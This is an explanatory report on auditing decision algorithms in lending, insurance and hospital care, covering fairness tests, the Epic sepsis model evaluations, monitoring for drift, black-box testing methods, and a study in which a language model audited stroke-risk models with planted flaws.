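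In a 2019 working paper, Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest rates than other borrowers in the same cell, by about 0.08 percentage points on loans to buy a home and 0.04 on refinancing. On a $200,000 loan, 0.08 points is about $160 a year. The published version estimates the total cost to minority borrowers at over $450 million a year.

The working paper reported that online lenders' price gaps were about 40% smaller than those of traditional lenders. In the published article, their gaps were similar to other lenders' on loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which many borrowers with small down payments use. Removing the loan officer therefore does not reliably remove the price gap. An algorithm can learn which borrowers are unlikely to shop around and charge them more, even if it has no data on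 race.

The conclusion again depends on what the data includes. A borrower can pay "discount points", an upfront fee, in exchange for a lower interest rate. In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2021), Bhutta and Hizmo studied FHA loans using data on interest rates, points and fees. Minority borrowers paid higher interest rates but fewer points, and the two differences cancelled out. Lenders offered everyone the same combinations of rates and points, but the groups chose differently. In an audit that uses only interest rates, this difference in choices can look like discrimination, although a lender could also steer some customers towards the more expensive options.

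### The outcome test

The outcome test seems to avoid the need for control variables. If a bank holds applicants from a protected group to a stricter standard, those it approves should default less often than other borrowers. The auditor compares default rates among approved borrowers. Equal rates suggest equal standards, and a lower rate in the protected group suggests discrimination.

The flaw is that the bank's standard sets the highest risk it will approve, while the default rate is an average over everyone it approves. Suppose each group has 200 applicants, with the following true risks of default.

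| Risk of default | Comparison applicants | Protected applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 150, all approved | 50, all approved |
| 5% | None | 100, all approved |
| 9% | 50, all approved | 50, all refused |
| Expected defaults among approved | 6 of 200 (3.0%) | 5.5 of 150 (3.7%) |

The bank is discriminating against the protected group, since it refuses those applicants at a 9% risk of default but accepts comparison applicants at the same risk. The outcome test would wrongly indicate that the bank favours the protected group, because its protected borrowers default more often. The comparison group's average default rate is lower because it includes many very safe applicants. Even if the bank treated the groups equally and approved everyone, the default rates would be 3% for the comparison group and 5% for the protected group, and the test would still wrongly indicate favouritism towards the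 protected group.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The auditor should compare the riskiest people approved in each group, here 9% and 5%, rather than the group averages. That is hard from records, because the auditor has to work out who only just qualified, and there may be few such people. It is easier if the bank applies a strict cut-off to a score the auditor can see. The auditor can then compare borrowers just above the cut-off, provided the bank made few exceptions.

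One lawyer interviewed by Black and colleagues described a related check. The lawyer's institution compares a model's predicted default rate for each racial group with the group's historical rate, and considers the fair lending risk low if the model doesn't make the disparity worse. This is a sensible test of calibration, but the historical rates reflect any earlier discrimination in whom the lender approved. A model can also match a group's average and still rank the people within that group badly, so that it refuses many who would have repaid.

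### Insurance

In 2017, the news organisation ProPublica and Consumer Reports made a similar comparison for car insurance, comparing premiums with average claims by postcode in California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas. Some insurers charged as much as 30% more in minority neighbourhoods than in other areas with similar average claims. Insurers objected that claims averaged across the whole market don't reflect each company's own customers. The objection has some merit, but outsiders can't test it because the companies don't publish their losses by postcode.

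The most thorough published test of an insurance model is probably still the Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007). The agency studied about two million car insurance policies. It identified customers' race from Social Security records and estimates based on surnames and neighbourhoods. It found that scores based on credit history predicted claims, and using them raised Black customers' average predicted risk by about 10% and Hispanic customers' by about 4%.

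The agency then tested whether the scores predicted claims only because they stood in for race. It added race to the statistical model, so that the scores could no longer gain predictive power by identifying a customer's group. The increases shrank by only about one percentage point, which suggests that the scores were mostly measuring something else related to claims. The agency also tried and failed to build an alternative score that predicted claims as well with a smaller racial gap. This was an early search for a less discriminatory alternative, with far less computing power than a lender has today, so the failure is weak evidence about what a modern search would find. Critics of the study, including one of the agency's commissioners, objected that insurers had chosen which data to hand over.

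Newer results are scarce. The public can't get approval rates or price gaps from the compliance reports that Colorado's insurers file. One vendor who spoke to Black and colleagues had seen no regular bias testing in insurance and did not expect insurers to start unless the law required it.

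## Audits of health algorithms from patient records

US hospitals usually record patients' race, and they can follow patients whether a model ranked them high or low. Auditors of health algorithms therefore seldom have to estimate race from surnames or guess what would have happened to people with low rankings. But illness is harder to define than loan default, and a doctor who acts on a model's warning may change the outcome the auditor needs to check that warning.

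### The care-management score

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a large academic hospital that used one of the most common of these algorithms. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to produce a risk score for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

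The researchers had more information than outside auditors usually get. They had the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, along with the patients' self-reported race. They also had the algorithm's inputs, its training target, and the patients' later diagnoses, laboratory results and costs.

They asked whether patients with the same score were equally ill:

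average illness of Black patients with score R = average illness of white patients with score R

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk scores, with worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

The disparity arose because the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict next year's medical costs, as was standard in the industry. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Poverty, distance from clinics, mistrust and doctors' behaviour can all prevent an ill person from getting care, which lowers that person's medical costs but not their need for care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same score.

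An audit of the algorithm's accuracy at predicting costs would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059 respectively. The adverse impact ratio (AIR) would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, an AIR of about 1.6 in their favour. But they were so much sicker on average that selecting patients by illness would have chosen far more of them.

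Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the disparity with a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used each patient's actual health, so its result is an ideal that no available model achieves.

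To test the effect of a new target, the researchers trained three models on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table shows the highest-scoring 3% of the patients kept out of training.

| Training target | Black share of the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
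| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients but captured fewer of the most expensive patients. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. A new target that combined health and cost removed 84% of the bias, measured by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than White patients with the same scores.

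Doctors' review did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from a random choice among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer's choice of target was defensible, since the programme partly aims to save money. The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect target too, because people who seldom see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses, so it may also understate illness among those with poor access to care. The ideal target would be how much each patient would benefit from the programme, but no record contains that.

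### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, offers hospitals a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score every few minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had adequately evaluated it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays and caught 843 cases of sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Sepsis occurred in 12% of the flagged stays.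 Flagging the same number of stays at random would have caught about 18% of cases.

The two sets of figures differ largely because Epic defined sepsis differently. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore been trained to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition was of little use to hospitals.

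Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before launch. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The low threshold does not explain the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds, and a higher threshold would have missed even more cases. The 183 patients, who had sepsis but did not get antibiotics promptly, are a better argument, but staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

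Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much of the model's accuracy depended on scores made after doctors already suspected sepsis. Across 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, the AUC was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, with only the scores from before staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Part of this fall may reflect how little data the model had so early in a stay. But a model that uses doctors' orders as inputs can also score well because those orders reflect what the doctors already suspect, a problem known as label leakage.

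### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records, and it uses the international definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, which requires signs of organ damage around the time of a suspected infection. Epic began work on it in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

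Three papers published in 2026 evaluated the new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues) covered four health systems, including Michigan's. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues) covered the hospitals of Mass General Brigham in the north-eastern US. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues) used records from three hospitals around Boston that had not retrained the model.

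| Evaluation | Version | Hospital visits and stays | AUC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | Old | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | New, tuned locally | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | New, trained locally | 198,494 | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | New, not tuned | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

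The new version is clearly better, beating the old one at every site and threshold in the four health systems. But the old version's AUC on those same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so some of the apparent progress since 2021 comes from different patients and a different definition of sepsis.

The new version also depends less on doctors' suspicions. Its AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when Dutta and colleagues removed scores produced after the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores produced before the first lactate test.

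The evaluators' other choices affect the results as much as the model. At Mass General Brigham, 5,832 patients had sepsis under Sepsis-3, but only 2,366 did under a definition based on the one Medicare uses to judge hospitals. The model's AUC was 0.89 with Sepsis-3 and 0.94 with the Medicare-based definition. More than two-thirds of the visits were to emergency departments and ended with the patient going home, and the model easily ranked most of those patients as low risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

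Excluding patients can also make a model look better than it is. The new version is unreliable in the first hour if a patient has no blood count, so Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who became septic in that hour. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would reduce the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

### Counting stays or counting alerts

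The AUCs in the table are calculated with one prediction per visit or stay, usually its highest score. A nurse, however, deals with alerts one at a time. Suppose a patient sets off false alarms on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, then another alert on Friday, two hours before sepsis begins. Tuttle and colleagues, in their analysis by stay, would count one success and ignore the three false alarms, because for septic patients they used only the last eight hours before onset.

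They then analysed the same records hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six when they counted by hospital stay. Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first to spare staff. When the researchers simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts muted later correct ones.

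Performance fell less at other hospitals. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 for individual predictions over the next eight hours, using a locally trained model, which probably helped. The Boston researchers also calculated the AUC separately for each hour since admission and averaged the results, so the model's score did not benefit from the fact that sepsis usually appears early in a stay. This is a harder test, and arguably a better measure of how much information an alert adds for a nurse who already knows when the patient arrived.

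### A procedure for finding failures

An average over thousands of patients can hide a small group for whom a model fails badly. *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022), by Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues, sets out a procedure for finding such groups in five stages: scoping, mapping, artefact collection, testing and reflection. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* explains that these stages come from an earlier framework by Raji and colleagues, who drew on safety methods from other industries. A 2022 audit by Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues of a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays shows what the procedure can add to a test of accuracy.

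In the scoping stage, the auditors write down what the model is for and whom its mistakes could hurt. For example, a hip-fracture detector might read X-rays in an emergency department before a radiologist is available. If it misses a fracture, a patient may go home and walk on a broken hip. A false alarm may lead to an unnecessary scan.

Mapping means listing the ways in which the model could fail. The auditors can rank these with failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method that typically scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores. These scores are invented:

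| Possible failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a fracture in diseased bone | 8 | 3 | 7 | 168 |
| Misses a fracture beside a metal implant | 8 | 2 | 5 | 80 |
| Mistakes a skin fold for a fracture | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30 |

Auditors use the product to decide where to look first. As with Canada's impact score, a severe but rare failure can receive a low overall score, so auditors should also check every failure with a high severity score.

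The auditors next collect artefacts, such as descriptions of the training images, earlier test results and the instructions for users. They test the model overall, then on the subgroups that the mapping identified, and examine individual errors for unexpected patterns.

The hip-fracture model had a very high overall accuracy, with an AUC of 0.994 compared with an average of 0.969 for five radiologists. On images from an outside hospital, the model's AUC was 0.980. But the audit found two obstacles to safe use. The model made more errors on abnormal bones, such as those of patients with Paget's disease, which disrupts the renewal of bone. Its scores also shifted at the outside hospital, so the original cut-off no longer gave the intended balance between missed fractures and false alarms. The AUC did not reflect this shift because it depends only on how the model ranks patients.

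At the reflection stage, the auditors decide what to do about the failures. A hospital could use its own images to choose a new cut-off before launch, and tell doctors not to rely on the model for patients with known bone disease. According to *Beyond ideals*, the audit report should include the artefacts, datasets, test results, plans for reducing risk and any later changes to the system. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, a review of the field, found no harmonised guidance on the roles an audit team needs and no formal requirement for how often to repeat an audit.

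### Why fairness measures conflict

Tests on subgroups often produce contradictory verdicts, because a disease is more common in some groups than in others. The formula for positive predictive value (PPV) given earlier can be rearranged, with p again standing for the proportion of a group who have the disease:

false positive rate = sensitivity × (p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) ÷ PPV)

If a model has the same sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) in two groups with different disease prevalence, its false positive rates must differ, unless it raises no false alarms or catches no cases. For example, if 20% of group A and 10% of group B have a disease, and the model has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a PPV of 0.5 in both, the false positive rate is 15% in group A and about 6.7% in group B.

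| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 200 | 100 |
| Ill and flagged | 120 (60%) | 60 (60%) |
| Well and flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Flagged patients who are ill | 50% | 50% |
| Well patients flagged | 120 of 800 (15%) | 60 of 900 (6.7%) |

Patients who trigger an alert are equally likely to be sick in both groups, and the model detects the same share of each group's cases. But a healthy person in group A is more than twice as likely as one in group B to get a false alarm. The hospital could raise group A's cut-off until the false positive rates matched, but the model would then miss more of that group's sick patients.

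Full calibration creates a larger conflict, because it can make both error rates unequal even when nobody has treated either group carelessly. For example, a model might give everyone a risk of either 5% or 50%, with both figures correct in both groups. If each group has 900 patients, with 180 ill in group A and 90 in group B, the model must give the higher risk to exactly 300 people in A and 100 in B to match those totals. It then flags 150 of A's 180 cases (83%) but only 50 of B's 90 (56%), and the false positive rates are 21% in A and 6% in B.

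In the Boston sepsis records, 15.6% of flagged patients aged 34 to 69 had sepsis, compared with 13.7% of flagged patients over 69, so an alert indicated roughly the same probability of sepsis in both groups. But the false positive rate was 8.9% in the younger group and 32.2% in the older one. Sepsis was much more common in the older patients, which alone would have made their false positive rate about 2.7 times as high if sensitivity and PPV had been equal. The model also ranked older patients less accurately, with an AUC of 0.75 compared with 0.86.

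Which inequality matters more depends on how the score is used. Obermeyer and colleagues compared how ill each group was at the same score because the programme was meant to give scarce help to the sickest patients. For a sepsis alert that often leads to unnecessary antibiotics, unequal false positive rates matter more.

### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, also called a silent run, the model scores real patients as they arrive, but clinicians do not see the scores. Dutta and colleagues ran the new sepsis model this way from March to August 2024. The software stored a score for every patient every 15 minutes, and they later compared the scores with what had happened to the patients. Unlike a test on old records, a shadow run shows whether the model works with data as it arrives, including late laboratory results and missing entries.

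The other advantage is that alerts can't influence the outcomes. In the example above, the model flags 120 patients in group B, and 60 of them would deteriorate without treatment. If the alerts are live and nurses act on them and prevent 30 of those deteriorations, the records will show only 30 correct alerts out of 120, so the PPV appears to fall from 50% to 25%. Sensitivity appears to fall from 60% to 43%, because the records now contain 70 deteriorations and the model flagged 30 of them. The model therefore looks worse as its alerts prevent more deteriorations. If the hospital then retrained the model on these records, the model would learn to rate patients like those 30 as low risk.

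Live alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection when staff order cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, and the false alarm then enters the records as sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy they measured for the new version, whose alerts were live during their study. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts.

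A hospital therefore needs to do a shadow run before launch. Afterwards, it could get similar evidence by withholding a random share of alerts, but this is hard to justify if staff believe the alerts save lives.

Even a good shadow run measures only accuracy, not whether nurses would respond to the alerts or whether patients would benefit. The evidence that the Epic model benefits patients is weak. In one before-and-after study, the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower once alerts began. But Dutta and colleagues point out that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff looking harder for sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate without preventing any deaths.

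### Drift and monitoring

A model can become less accurate after launch as patients, treatments or record-keeping change, which is called drift. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* offers two explanations. The model may have become less accurate on patients with a new disease, or the alerts may have been correct but more than an overstretched staff could handle. Counting alerts can't show which explanation is right. An analysis by the news site STAT found that the model's accuracy had fallen over time as the patient population changed, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022).

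Differences between hospitals also suggest how a model might perform when one hospital's patients change. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the old version of the Epic sepsis model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A hospital that opens a cancer centre, for example, should probably test its sepsis model again.

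For routine monitoring, some researchers recommend statistical process control, which factories use to spot faults in production. The hospital sets a normal range for a measure and investigates when a result falls outside it. For PPV, a common range is

PPV ± 3 × √(PPV × (1 − PPV) ÷ number of alerts)

If a hospital has 200 alerts a month and 13% are usually correct, a monthly PPV anywhere from 6% to 20% would not set off an investigation, so a fall by half could be missed. With 2,000 alerts a month, the range narrows to between 11% and 15%. Small hospitals, and anyone monitoring a small group of patients, therefore need to pool results over longer periods or with other hospitals.

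Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC every week and detected no drift, but they had about 240 sepsis cases a week across the whole system and covered less than six months. The two smallest hospitals, both critical access hospitals, had only about four cases a week between them. Such hospitals can learn more quickly from checks that don't require outcomes, such as the number of alerts per patient, the share of missing laboratory results and the average age of the patients the model scores. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to review individual cases, but doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate.

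## Testing a deployed model through its inputs and outputs

Auditors who work from records can study only people who applied for a loan or fell ill, while those with black-box access can invent their own cases. With invented cases, no risk factor is missing from the data and nobody has to guess an applicant's race. But an invented applicant may not resemble anyone who borrows from the bank, and auditors may then learn little about the bank's customers.

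### From a suspicion to a result

Suppose a bank's model reads the whole application form, including the applicant's name, and an auditor suspects that it favours white applicants. The auditor can test whether replacing a typically white name with a typically Black one lowers the approval rate. The broader question of whether the model is fair is too vague to test.

The auditor then needs realistic applications, such as real ones with the identifying details removed. The choice of inputs can greatly affect the result. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 auditors, who each measured the difference between the rates at which a language model flagged online comments about two groups. That difference can range from −1 to 1. When the auditors had similar samples of comments, the middle 90% of their estimates spanned 0.14. When the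 samples differed greatly in composition, the middle 90% spanned 1.81, and many auditors found a difference in the wrong direction.

Next, the auditor makes two copies of each application that differ only in the name, using many names so that no single one determines the result. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the auditor sends each copy several times. Pairs in which both copies get the same decision don't favour either group, so McNemar's test, a standard method for paired decisions, uses only the others:

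difference in standard errors = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which the model approved only the white-named copy, and c is the number in which it approved only the Black-named copy. If b is 40 and c is 10, the difference is 4.2 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. If b is 27 and c is 23, the difference is 0.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance, even though the two copies again got different decisions in 50 pairs.

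Finally, the auditor repeats the test on fresh applications. This matters most after a long search, because an auditor who tried 20 sets of names and reported only the worst result would probably see a smaller gap the next time.

### Changes that should not matter

A paired test on race belongs to a broader family of tests in which the auditor changes something irrelevant and checks that the output stays the same. A credit model's output should not depend on the order of the fields on a form. A deterioration model should give the same risk whether the patient's temperature arrives in Celsius or, correctly labelled, in Fahrenheit. The auditor doesn't need to know the right answer for any case, only how two answers should relate. The auditor can also test the direction of a change. For example, another missed payment should not lower an applicant's estimated risk of default.

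These tests are reliable only if their rules are correct. Liu and Yang (2026) point out in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* that patients with low blood pressure also did badly in the International Stroke Trial. An accurate stroke model would therefore fail a test that required predicted risk to rise with blood pressure. Passing many tests doesn't show that a model is useful, either. A model that gives every patient the same risk will pass every test that checks whether irrelevant changes alter the output.

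### Searching for weak subgroups

When an auditor doesn't know in advance which patients a model might fail, a program can search combinations of characteristics, such as women over 80 with an irregular heartbeat, for groups with unusually poor predictions. If the auditor knows the patients' outcomes, the program can look for high error rates. Otherwise, it can look for groups whose predicted risk differs from what their characteristics, taken separately, would imply. The difference might be an error or a real medical interaction, so someone has to investigate it.

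Searching for groups on which a model is less accurate produces false alarms. With 25 yes-or-no inputs, there are 2,300 combinations of three. Even if the model were equally accurate for all of them, testing each at the usual 5% level would flag about 115. Many programs save time by building groups one condition at a time and keeping the most promising, but they can miss a group whose conditions matter only in combination. No program can find a group that the data doesn't describe, so if a hospital doesn't record patients' languages, a search won't reveal that its model fails people who speak little English.

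### Surrogate models

To build a surrogate, the auditor needs the model's predictions for thousands of inputs. The usual measure of how faithfully the surrogate imitates the model is

R² = 1 − (average squared difference between surrogate and model) ÷ (variance of the model's predictions)

An R² of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the model exactly. It doesn't mean that either of them is right about patients.

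The method assumes that the auditor's inputs cover the situations in which the model will be used, and that the surrogate's form is flexible enough to capture what the model does. A surrogate can also match the model well on average but poorly for the patients the auditor is worried about. For example, if the model's predictions have a variance of 1, a surrogate that is off by 1 for one patient in a hundred and perfect for the rest still has an R² of 0.99.

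### SHAP and LIME

Explanation scores divide a single prediction among the model's inputs. They suit an applicant who asks why the bank refused her, since she doesn't need a description of the whole model. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP.

LIME builds a surrogate for a model's behavior around one applicant. It generates similar applicants, records the model's predictions for them and fits a simple formula to those predictions, giving the most weight to the closest applicants. The result depends on what counts as close. Suppose a model's estimate of default risk jumps when debts exceed 60% of income, and the applicant's debts are 63%. If LIME tries only debt levels between 61% and 65%, debt appears not to matter. If it tries levels between 50% and 75%, debt may appear to be the main reason for the applicant's refusal.

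SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit. It starts from a typical prediction and reveals the applicant's characteristics one at a time, recording how much each changes the prediction. These changes depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over every possible order. Suppose an applicant has high debts and a missed payment. Her predicted risk of default is 5% with neither revealed, 10% with only the debts, 15% with only the missed payment, and 40% with both. Revealing the debts adds 5 points if they come first and 25 if they come second, so their score is the average, 15. The missed payment gets 20, and the two scores add up to the full increase of 35 points.

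A bank using SHAP must choose the comparison group that defines a "typical" prediction. In a hypothetical example, each percentage point of debt adds 0.5 points of risk and each missed payment adds 6.

| | Applicant | All applicants, average | Score | Approved applicants, average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt as a percentage of income | 50 | 32 | 9 | 30 | 10 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 11.4 |

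The applicant's main problem is debt when she is compared with all applicants, but missed payments when she is compared with only approved applicants, even though the model and the method are the same.

Correlated inputs cause further disagreement. Suppose a model uses an applicant's income but not her postcode. Some versions of SHAP still give postcode a score, because it helps predict her income. Others change each input independently and correctly give postcode a score of zero, but they may query the model about applicants who are very unlikely to exist, such as a pensioner with a 40-year mortgage and no credit history.

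Blattner, Stark and colleagues tested lending tools' explanations and their searches for fairer models in a study published by the non-profit FinRegLab. They checked whether changing the variables a tool gave as reasons for a refusal changed the model's prediction. Some tools reliably identified variables that did, even for complex models, but the tools varied in quality and often gave different reasons for the same refusal. US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, so the choice of tool can affect what an applicant does next. One tool might lead her to pay off a credit card, while another might lead her to wait until an old missed payment drops off her record. An auditor can check a stated reason as the researchers did, by changing the relevant input and seeing whether the decision changes.

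### A blinded test with planted flaws

Auditors seldom know how many faults they have missed. In November 2026, Liu and Yang avoided this problem by planting the faults themselves. They used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. They trained models to predict two outcomes from 25 facts about each patient on entry: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. For each outcome, they trained a logistic regression, a neural network, gradient-boosted trees and an explainable boosting machine, which mostly adds up a separate curve for each input. All eight models had an AUC of about 0.79 on patients who joined the trial later.

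The researchers then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy. Some copies predicted too low a risk for a small group, such as women with a severe type of stroke. Others reversed an established risk factor, so that, for example, older patients appeared safer. The rest had a sudden step with no medical basis, such as a drop in risk at blood pressures above 179. Researchers usually measure such changes in log-odds:

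log-odds = ln(risk ÷ (1 − risk))

The subgroup and step flaws changed the log-odds by 1, enough to turn a risk of 20% into one of about 8%.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could write code that sent inputs to a model and returned predictions, but it had no other access. It was instructed to describe what the model computed and to list problems and unexpected relationships. The instructions didn't mention planted flaws and were the same for clean and flawed models of the same kind. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions that typically took 16 minutes and 12 rounds of code. Liu and Yang fixed the scoring rules before the first session, and a program applied them. The auditor never used its code to try to look inside the model or the tool in these sessions.

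GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 sessions on flawed models. The three sessions on each model always agreed, so the result amounts to 23 of 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 99%. It missed only the smallest reversal, which affected a disorder of spatial perception in a logistic regression.

A script that the researchers wrote found all 24, and none of its 45 reports failed their check. The comparison favours the script, because the researchers knew which kinds of flaw to look for, gave it a list of established risk factors and had it use the same measures as the check. GPT-6 Astra had to supply the medical knowledge itself, but its instructions also named the three kinds of problem, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would find a fault that nobody had thought to describe. Finding such faults is the main reason to want a general auditor. A hospital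 that already knows which faults to look for is probably better off writing a script.

GPT-6 Astra also reported a great many other problems. The check required a reported step or subgroup to change the average log-odds by at least 0.25, and a reported reversal to appear in the model's average behaviour. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 655 (60%) failed. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10%. After seeing the results, they sorted the failures by what the models actually did:

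| Reported problem | Checkable reports | Passed | Present but too small | True of some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Reversed direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| **All** | **1,089** | **434** | **412** | **79** | **164** |

Most of the failed reports were therefore trivial rather than false. The small steps came from the boosted trees and the boosting machines, whose predictions change in steps by design. The median step was 0.15, enough to raise a 20% risk to 22.5%. But the researchers chose these categories after seeing the results, and "too small" has no lower limit, so it includes steps that no doctor would care about. Another 164 reports, 15% of those checked, described something the program couldn't find at all.

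The planted flaw came first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful sessions. But a hospital wouldn't know whether its model had a serious flaw, and GPT-6 Astra also listed problems in 21 of the 24 sessions on clean models. In 11 of those 21, the program couldn't find the first problem listed. A program that checks every report against the model before a person reads the list would remove many of these false leads. These checks require only more queries to the model, with no need for data on patients' outcomes.

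GPT-6 Astra's surrogates were very faithful, with an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an analyst's surrogate. They were also longer, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42, which probably explains part of the advantage. Both were too long for a clinician to take in at a glance. For two neural networks without planted flaws, the researchers also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights, and R² was 0.951, compared with 0.947 from queries alone. Because there were no planted flaws to find, this small comparison can't show whether weights help an auditor find them.

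A faithful description of a model includes its mistakes, so the relationships it describes may not hold in new patients. Of the relationships GPT-6 Astra extracted from the clean models, 601 were not on the list of established risk factors. Only 11% of these held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. After the researchers discarded the relationships that failed in the training data, a third of the rest held, about the same share as for an ordinary statistical scan without a language model.

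### What is different about language models

A credit scorecard gives the same application the same score every time. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so it may approve an application at noon and refuse it a minute later. If it approves a given application with probability p, two identical copies get different decisions with probability

2 × p × (1 − p)

which is 18% when p is 0.9. An auditor who sent each version once could find that 18% of decisions changed with the applicant's name when the name had no effect at all.

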